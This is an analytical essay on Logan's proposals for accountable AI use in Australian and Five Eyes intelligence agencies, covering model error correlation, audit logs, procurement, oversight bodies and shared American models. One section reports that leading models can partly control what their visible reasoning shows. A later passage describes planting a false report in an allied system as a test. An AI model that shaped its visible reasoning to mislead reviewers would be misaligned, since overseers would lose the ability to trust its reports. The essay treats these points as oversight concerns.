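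The cabinet cares most about how far to trust an answer when the models agree. If their errors are independent, an agreed answer is wrong only about 1.2 per cent of the time, so the second model is very useful. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, an agreed answer is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If the errors coincide completely, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the second model adds confidence without making the answer more reliable.

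An agency can estimate how correlated the two models' errors are by testing both on past cases. It should treat the average with caution, because the correlation may vary by subject. The models could make different mistakes about trade and shipping but the same mistakes about a closed government if both were trained on the same few foreign commentators. A human source inside the port would probably help more than a third model.

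### The records that models now keep

Logan's premise that AI leaves no readable record has become less accurate. Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can keep logs of what they searched for and which files they opened. An inquiry could read such a log like any other document and find, for example, that the system never opened the one intercept that contradicted its conclusion.

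A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to how it reaches its answers. By late 2026, researchers had found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can partly control what their visible reasoning shows.

Officials' memos have a similar weakness, since an official may write down the reasons that look best. Historians deal with this by comparing memos with letters, diaries and events. An investigator could likewise check a model's written reasoning against the log and the underlying reports. If the reasoning relied on an intercept that the log showed the system had never opened, the investigator would have good reason to distrust that reasoning. So Logan is wrong, or at least out of date, in saying that AI leaves no such record, but her tests work better with these records.

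### Secrecy around the machine

In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) argues that AI makes it even harder to hold governments accountable for national security decisions, which were already among the least transparent they make. Deeks calls this problem a double black box. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, and the inner box is the AI system, which even its users struggle to understand. Even if engineers could explain a model perfectly, the explanation might stay classified.

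Logan's example takes for granted that the ICTY's procedure was mostly open, even though its evidence was sometimes opaque. Lawyers cross-examined witnesses, usually in public, and the judges published long reasons that other people could attack. This openness about its own work allowed the tribunal to manage with little transparency about the events. An intelligence agency that relies on AI may lack both kinds of transparency.

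Bellaby argues that secrecy cuts people inside intelligence agencies off from outside criticism, and that colleagues may come to see dissent as betrayal. They can also defend a biased result as neutral because a machine calculated it, a habit known as tech-washing. People whom the system misjudges may never find out and so be unable to appeal. Bellaby accepts that agencies need some secrecy and does not call for complete transparency. But if he is right about the culture, an agency could appoint an official challenger who rarely challenges anything. The challenger would need a security clearance and a career that did not depend on the people who wanted the answer.

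Bianca Baggiarini, also at ANU, is more doubtful about transparency than Logan. Baggiarini (2024) calls the desire for algorithmic transparency "misguided" because, in her view, algorithmic systems conceal things even as they widen what people can see, partly through anonymity and fragmentation. If a dozen offices and several machines each contribute to an assessment, publishing one machine's code won't reveal who decided. She concludes that AI-enabled decisions about war are likely to undermine democratic legitimacy.

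Logan shares the doubt about transparency but is much more hopeful about accountability. The Srebrenica trials partly support her view, since those killings also involved many units and the tribunal still traced responsibility to named officers. But those officers belonged to a chain of command, with ranks and duties that the judges could examine. An assessment that passes through several agencies and a private vendor may have no such chain unless someone sets it up beforehand. Erskine and Miller describe a proposal for doing so from their colleague Mitja Sienknecht, who wants an oversight body that would make "proxy responsibility" possible. Designated people would take responsibility for AI-informed decisions when no one else was clearly responsible. Someone would then have to answer for each decision, although that person might have had little control over the result.

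### Beyond decisions to go to war

Logan writes here about decisions to go to war, so applying her three tests to the daily work of intelligence agencies is an inference. It seems reasonable, since leaders rely partly on analysts' routine assessments when deciding whether to go to war, but some of the tests would be less practical than others.

Software can easily save the model version, the request and the sources for every assessment. Analysts already look for corroboration, and would mainly have to learn not to count a second model as a fully separate source. Contestability takes much more work. An agency can't appoint an opponent for every translated newspaper article, so it would have to reserve formal challenges for assessments that might lead to force or seriously harm someone.

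Nobody knows in advance which routine items will matter. A model's summary of a provincial newspaper might attract no attention in March but help persuade a cabinet to send warships in June. The agency could still have the summary challenged in June, but only if it had kept its records from March.

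## What Logan recommends for Australian agencies and their Five Eyes partners

Logan's three tests for AI evidence will be of little use in a crisis if agencies have already bought models that they can't inspect and have never measured. Her 2025 policy brief, one of the set that Erskine compiled for the Department of Defence, spends about a page on five proposals for what to do beforehand. Logan gives no costs and rarely says which body should act.

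### Buying or building models

Logan wants Australia to decide whether its defence and intelligence agencies should buy LLMs, build them or do some of each, and to use that decision to limit the models' epistemic weaknesses. Without a policy, agencies will make this choice by default through individual purchases. The decision would probably fall to Defence and the Office of National Intelligence.

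Writing the policy would cost little, but building a leading model would be expensive, since American developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing. An Australian model trained on the same web pages would also contain just as little information about closed governments. An agency could instead adapt a model whose weights the developer has released, as Scale AI did with Llama. That would cost far less and keep the agency's questions secret, but the model would still reflect the developer's choice of training data.

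She also proposes common procurement guidelines, with oversight, for generative AI tools that feed into decisions. Ten agencies negotiating together could demand better terms than one agency could, such as the right to test a model and advance notice when the vendor changes it. The main drawback is delay. If approval took nine months, agencies would always be using models at least nine months old. They could reduce the delay by approving a vendor and a use once, then rerunning a fixed set of tests on each new version.

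Guidelines also need somebody to enforce them. Many ordinary public service agencies fail to report properly on their use of AI, according to Johnson (2026) in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*.

### Regulating data markets

Logan wants Australia to regulate data markets, and its own access to them, through its alliances. The proposal is meant to address information scarcity, since private firms hold much of the data that agencies want. It is the hardest of her proposals to interpret because she gives it only one sentence.

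Regulation could mean limiting what data brokers collect and sell, or setting the terms on which agencies buy from them. These aims conflict, because a strict law would protect Australians' privacy but leave agencies less data to buy. Parliament would have to decide how much weight to give each. Many of the firms are American and partly outside its jurisdiction, which is presumably why Logan mentions alliances.

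The proposal's biggest drawback could be a loss of privacy. If Australia banned the sale of its citizens' location records and its agencies then obtained the same records from an American partner, the ban would protect people from advertisers but not from their own government. A full version of the proposal would need a rule on whether Australian limits still apply to data that comes from an ally.

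### What the Inspector-General found

Logan's brief responds to an inquiry by Christopher Jessup, Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security until 2026. His office sent written questions to six agencies between January and April 2024 and followed up on the answers (Jessup 2024, *Preliminary Inquiry*). The agencies were mainly using AI to translate and to find connections in large, messy datasets. None was letting it act or decide on its own, though a few wanted to explore more autonomy. Some had set up AI ethics boards, and some were using AI to monitor other AI.

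Jessup found no problems of legality, propriety or human rights. He recommended that agencies keep improving their governance of AI, make their systems easier to audit, and stay in touch with the officials writing AI policy.

These findings are reassuring about intentions and procedures but provide much less evidence about whether the tools work. The inquiry took three months, began with the agencies' own accounts, and produced a public report with no error rates.

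The office could examine agencies' use of AI much more closely. Its staff can enter agencies' premises and search their systems directly, according to IGIS's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026). In a formal inquiry, the Inspector-General can make people produce documents and answer questions under oath. Inspectors give priority to new capabilities, and since June 2026 their remit has covered all ten agencies in the intelligence community. An inspector could therefore choose an AI-assisted assessment and use the logs to see whether the analyst checked the model's sources.

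But the inspector would check for legality, propriety and respect for human rights. An assessment could meet all three standards and still be wrong about whether a neighbour plans a blockade. An agency that relied on a tool it knew to be unreliable might be acting improperly, but only if somebody had measured the tool's reliability.

Staffing is another limit. The office completed 74 inspections in 2024–25 with 49 ongoing employees. IGIS's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) attributes the office's failure to reach full strength to slow security clearances and a competitive job market. The office has since taken on four more agencies. It has a technical adviser on secondment and does not use AI in its core oversight work.

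### Why accuracy is more than a matter of bias

Jessup reported that agencies were examining training datasets for bias. Logan welcomes this but thinks it too narrow. She argues that ethical use of AI in national security "includes well-informed, sceptical use", and that agencies should discuss accuracy in general, including how language and sourcing limit it.

Ethics boards usually worry about bias in the sense of error that falls unfairly on some group. A translation tool that garbles one message in twenty, whatever the speaker's dialect or religion, has no such bias. But it will garble about 500 of every 10,000 intercepted messages, and one of those may concern the minelayers. An agency could remove all such bias from a tool and still mislead a minister with it. Scepticism is therefore an ethical matter as well as a technical one, because people may die if a government acts on a false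 report.

Logan recommends a discussion across the whole sector, perhaps with a "sandbox-style" testing ground where agencies could try tools before buying them. One good reason to share a testing ground is that agencies could pool their test questions and measure a model's accuracy more precisely. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 83 to 94 per cent. If it scores 90 per cent on 900 questions, the range shrinks to about 88 to 92. Ten agencies together might have 900 suitable past cases even if one agency alone does not. Their files also contain questions whose answers never became public, so a model can't have memorised those answers from the internet.

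Agencies would have to spend experienced analysts' time on writing and marking the questions, and let rivals see their failures. They would also need a pass mark, which Logan does not suggest. Deeks offers one in Erskine's collection. She argues that states should hesitate to replace people with machines that are no more accurate, because adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. That standard is sensible for decisions about force, but probably too strict for a rough translation that a linguist will check.

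### Bringing the agencies into AI policy

Logan also objects to "wholesale exceptions" for national security in Australia's discussions of AI safety. She accepts that the final guidelines might not bind the agencies, but still wants the agencies to join the discussions, such as those run by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. This would require little beyond officials' time.

The Australian government's policy on the responsible use of AI, in force since September 2024, does not apply to the defence portfolio or the intelligence community, though both may adopt parts of it voluntarily. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation has published a statement on its use of AI and has an internal AI policy, according to ANU Cybernetics' *ASIO* (2026).

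New Zealand, by contrast, does not exclude its two intelligence agencies from its public-sector guidance on AI, although secrecy limits how much of it they can follow (Horsley, 2026, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*). Horsley, the country's Inspector-General, found that the agencies had been cautious and did not rely on AI outputs for decisions, but that their own guidance on AI was scattered across their filing systems. New Zealand's example suggests that a government can include its intelligence agencies in general AI guidance without making their work impossible.

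Jessup also wanted the agencies to take part in these discussions, partly so that they could defend their interests. He warned that rules designed for services to citizens might hinder legitimate covert work, and advised agencies to make sure that new laws did not prevent it. Logan hopes that agencies will learn from the discussions, and her proposal would achieve very little if they only defended their interests.

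Australia's wider approach to AI safety has changed since the workshops behind her brief. In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute, which would be an obvious partner for the testing ground she has in mind. Its National AI Plan, published a week later, relied mainly on existing laws, though mandatory guardrails had been proposed earlier. Johnson reports that the government has also scrapped a promised AI advisory body.

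The main official document for the intelligence agencies is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025), led by Heather Smith and Richard Maude. They concluded that agencies must deploy AI successfully, and proposed further measures to govern it. According to The Strategist's *AI is reshaping security, and the intelligence review sets good direction* (2025), these include common principles, a responsible senior officer and training for leaders. Smith and Maude also recommended a panel of technology advisers for the oversight bodies, and a review of agencies' use of AI by the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official who examines security laws.

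These measures overlap a good deal with Logan's proposals on procurement and oversight, but largely leave out her concern with knowledge. The commentary in The Strategist calls it curious that the review did not address what it means to know something, a question basic to both AI and intelligence.

### The case for moving faster

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute worry more about delay in adopting AI. They held joint workshops in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024. According to SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), managers had banned generative AI or confined it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. The study urges them to stop planning around current models and make "reasoned bets" on what models will do in three to five years.

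Logan recommends five actions: plan for continual upgrades, start automating parts of analysis immediately, build teams that combine people and machines, retrain and reward staff, and draw up a joint US-Australian plan. The study also predicted that analysts might "one day" have AI agents that collect data and choose their own steps, and such agents are now in wide use.

Logan and the study agree on more than their tone suggests. The study concedes that models invent facts and amplify bias, and that their reasoning is opaque. It recommends that analysts experiment in a safe testing area. Where nobody can explain an output, it suggests judging the AI like a human informant, by its track record and by corroboration, which is similar to the approach Logan borrows from the courts.

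Logan and the study differ first on what agencies should do while the evidence is incomplete. The study recommends that managers insist on early use, because an agency without AI may miss a pattern that the software would have found. Logan fears that the agency will believe a pattern that isn't there, and would have it settle its policy and test the tools first. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, takes the study's side in The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and the future of espionage* (2025), where she says that the job is "to take risk eyes wide open". But an agency can't do that if it has never measured a tool's errors, so her principle also supports Logan's testing ground.

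Another disagreement is about the people who check analysts' work. Workshop participants saw editing and review as slow, and expected that source-checking software could remove some layers of management. Logan's test of contestability seems to require those layers or a substitute. Smith and Maude also call rigorous challenge essential to good assessment. Practitioners at the workshops also warned that a very precise filter could leave analysts knowing less, because they build expertise by reading material that turns out to be only loosely relevant.

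The study's argument is stronger for translation and search, where a person can check the result against the original and waiting leaves messages unread. Logan is more persuasive about judging a secretive leader's intentions, because even a more powerful model would lack the leader's private conversations. The study recommends different thresholds for different levels of risk, so agencies could use both approaches.

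### Depending on American models

Logan says little about the Five Eyes directly, but her proposal on data markets implies that Australia would get some of its data through allies, in practice mostly the United States. Smith and Maude find that Australia's partners already give it information and technology it could not produce alone. SCSP reports that workshop participants saw a gap in technical depth between the American and Australian agencies.

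Dependence gives Australia much better models than it could build, but it also exposes Australian agencies to decisions made in Washington. If the American government restricted a vendor, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, an Australian agency that had built its work around that vendor's model might have to adopt the same restriction or lose compatibility with its American partner.

Shared models could also weaken the partnership's habit of comparing judgments, because national assessments that all drew on the same American model might repeat its mistakes.

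A proposal from Deeks could help detect this. She suggests that Australia consider testing how Five Eyes AI systems interact, in both cooperative and adversarial settings, in line with a "Five AIs Act" proposed in the US Congress. Testers might plant one false report about the port in an American system, let the partners exchange summaries as usual, and count how many national assessments later treated it as independently confirmed. The main obstacle may be that each country would have to expose some of its weaknesses to the others.

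American rules on training models also matter to Australia. An agency can't remove what a model has learned from a shared document as easily as it can withdraw the document from a database. If an American agency trained a model on Australian intercepts, Australia would lose some control over who could draw on them. If the agency trained the model on secrets that Americans may not show to foreigners, it might be unable to share the model with Australia at all.

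Congress has begun to deal with parts of this. A House intelligence bill included a section on harmonising policies for training or refining AI models with classified data. The 2026 act requires officials to identify AI systems that several American agencies could reuse, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. Reuse would make joint testing easier by leaving fewer systems to test, but it would also spread any flaw more widely. The committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, has a section on AI and intelligence sharing.

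Oversight remains mostly national. Canada's review body, NSIRA, is examining AI in national security, according to its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025). The five countries' inspectors can compare methods at meetings of a joint council, which Australia hosted in November 2024. But Australia's Inspector-General oversees only Australian agencies. If one of them relied on an assessment from an American model, the Inspector-General could examine how the agency used the assessment but would need the US government's cooperation to examine the model.
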